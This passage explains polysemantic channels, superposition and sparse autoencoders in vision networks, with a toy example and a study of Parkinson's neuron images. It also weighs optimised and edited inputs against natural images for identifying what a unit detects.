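A prediction can also fail because the channel has a second role that the probe did not reveal. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images optimised to activate the unit show whiskers, fur and shiny metal, so it does not seem to respond to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Channels that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic.

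Olah and colleagues suggest that they arise from superposition, in which a network spreads features over several channels to represent more features than it has channels. A toy layer with two channels can represent three features in this way:

| Feature present | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 1 |
| Blank paper | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can distinguish the three features if only one is present at each position. If channel 1 is active alone, the feature is an edge, and if both channels are active, it is paper. But channel 1 responds to both edges and paper, so neither name predicts all of its responses.

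A single probe may reveal only one of these roles. Averaging digits misaligned by 2 pixels reduces the edge response to 0.38 but leaves the paper response at 1, so channel 1 looks like a background channel. Vertical stripes that fill the image contain edges but no large blank areas, so they make the same channel look like an edge channel. A response-weighted average would blend the two roles and might resemble neither.

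Optimisation has the same weakness. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes a unit whose optimised image showed the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the optimiser had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs supported the broader description of the unit as responding to fur texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

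Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used on InceptionV1, try to separate the roles. If h is the list of channel outputs at one position, the autoencoder computes a longer list f of feature strengths, none of them negative, and reconstructs h as a weighted sum of fixed patterns dₖ. Training minimises, in the simplest version,

|h − Σ fₖ dₖ|² + λ Σ fₖ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. In the toy layer, suppose the patterns are (1, 0) for an edge, (0, 1) for a corner and (0.71, 0.71) for paper, each of length 1. The activity (1, 1) could be an edge plus a corner, with a total strength of 2, or paper alone, with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty favours paper. This answer would be wrong if the position actually contained both an edge and a corner.

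In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a convolutional network trained on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons. The neurons came from stem cells of healthy people and people with inherited Parkinson's disease, and the network learned to distinguish the healthy cells from three genetic forms of the disease. In one layer, some of the 512 channels responded to both mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and lysosomes, which break down waste. The autoencoder described that layer with 4,096 features, and the paper's examples show separate maps for single structures, such as the nuclear envelope.

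With the setting that Park and colleagues used to interpret the separated features, about three were active at each position, and the reconstruction left 72% of the variance in the layer's activity unexplained. A weaker penalty left 24% unexplained but used about 13 features at a time. A simple classifier still reached 88.2% accuracy on the sparser features, compared with 90.3% on the original channels, so they kept most of the information that distinguishes the four groups of cells. The unexplained variance could still include other roles of the mixed channels.

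The evidence that each feature has a single role consists largely of selected maps and optimised images, and the optimised images are open to the objections of Geirhos and colleagues. Predicting a feature's responses to new cells would be a stronger test. The autoencoder also learned its features from real images, so it may reconstruct activity produced by an average digit even less accurately than activity produced by real images. Experimenters who combine the autoencoder with class averages or noise should measure that error before naming any feature from such a probe.

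### The case for artificial inputs

The main reason to use artificial inputs, even if photographs are more helpful to people and closer to what the network normally receives, is that features in natural images occur together. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' faces may need only the eyes, but ordinary photographs cannot settle this if every face has eyes. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, because the optimiser adds only what increases the response. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat this argument and add that photographs cannot show features missing from the data set.

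Both works also recognise that, without any constraint, the optimiser produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but lie far from any natural image. The usual remedies are to penalise fine detail, to require that the response survive small shifts and rotations, or to restrict the optimiser to images from a model of real photographs. According to *Feature Visualization*, weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to real use, while strong constraints bring the correlations back. Noise inputs involve the same trade-off. White noise has no correlations but activates few deep channels, while images matched to a class activate more of them but restore some of the correlations.

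The occlusion experiment counts against the claim that optimised images help people find causes, but not against the principle that an experimenter can separate two features by varying one and holding the other fixed. Drawn shapes allow this more directly than optimised images, because the experimenter decides what changes.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the best example of units for which artificial and natural inputs indicate the same role. Olah and colleagues report that optimised images for these units show curves, and that the photographs which activate them most contain curves in the expected orientation. Drawn curves activate the units only near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They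 also examined the weights that produce and use the responses, and wrote a set of weights by hand that behaved much like the originals. They still do not rule out a rare second role.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore rather than confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including real images. They warn that even this combination may fail, because someone with access to a network can also manipulate which real images activate a unit most.

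Editing real images offers some of the advantages of both. To find out whether a channel detects the corner of a handwritten 7 or its long top stroke, we can round off the corner in some copies and shorten the free end of the stroke in others, changing about the same number of pixels each time. If the response falls only when we round the corner, the stroke's length was not the cause. The edited digits still resemble ordinary handwriting, so the network is more likely to process them as it does real ones.
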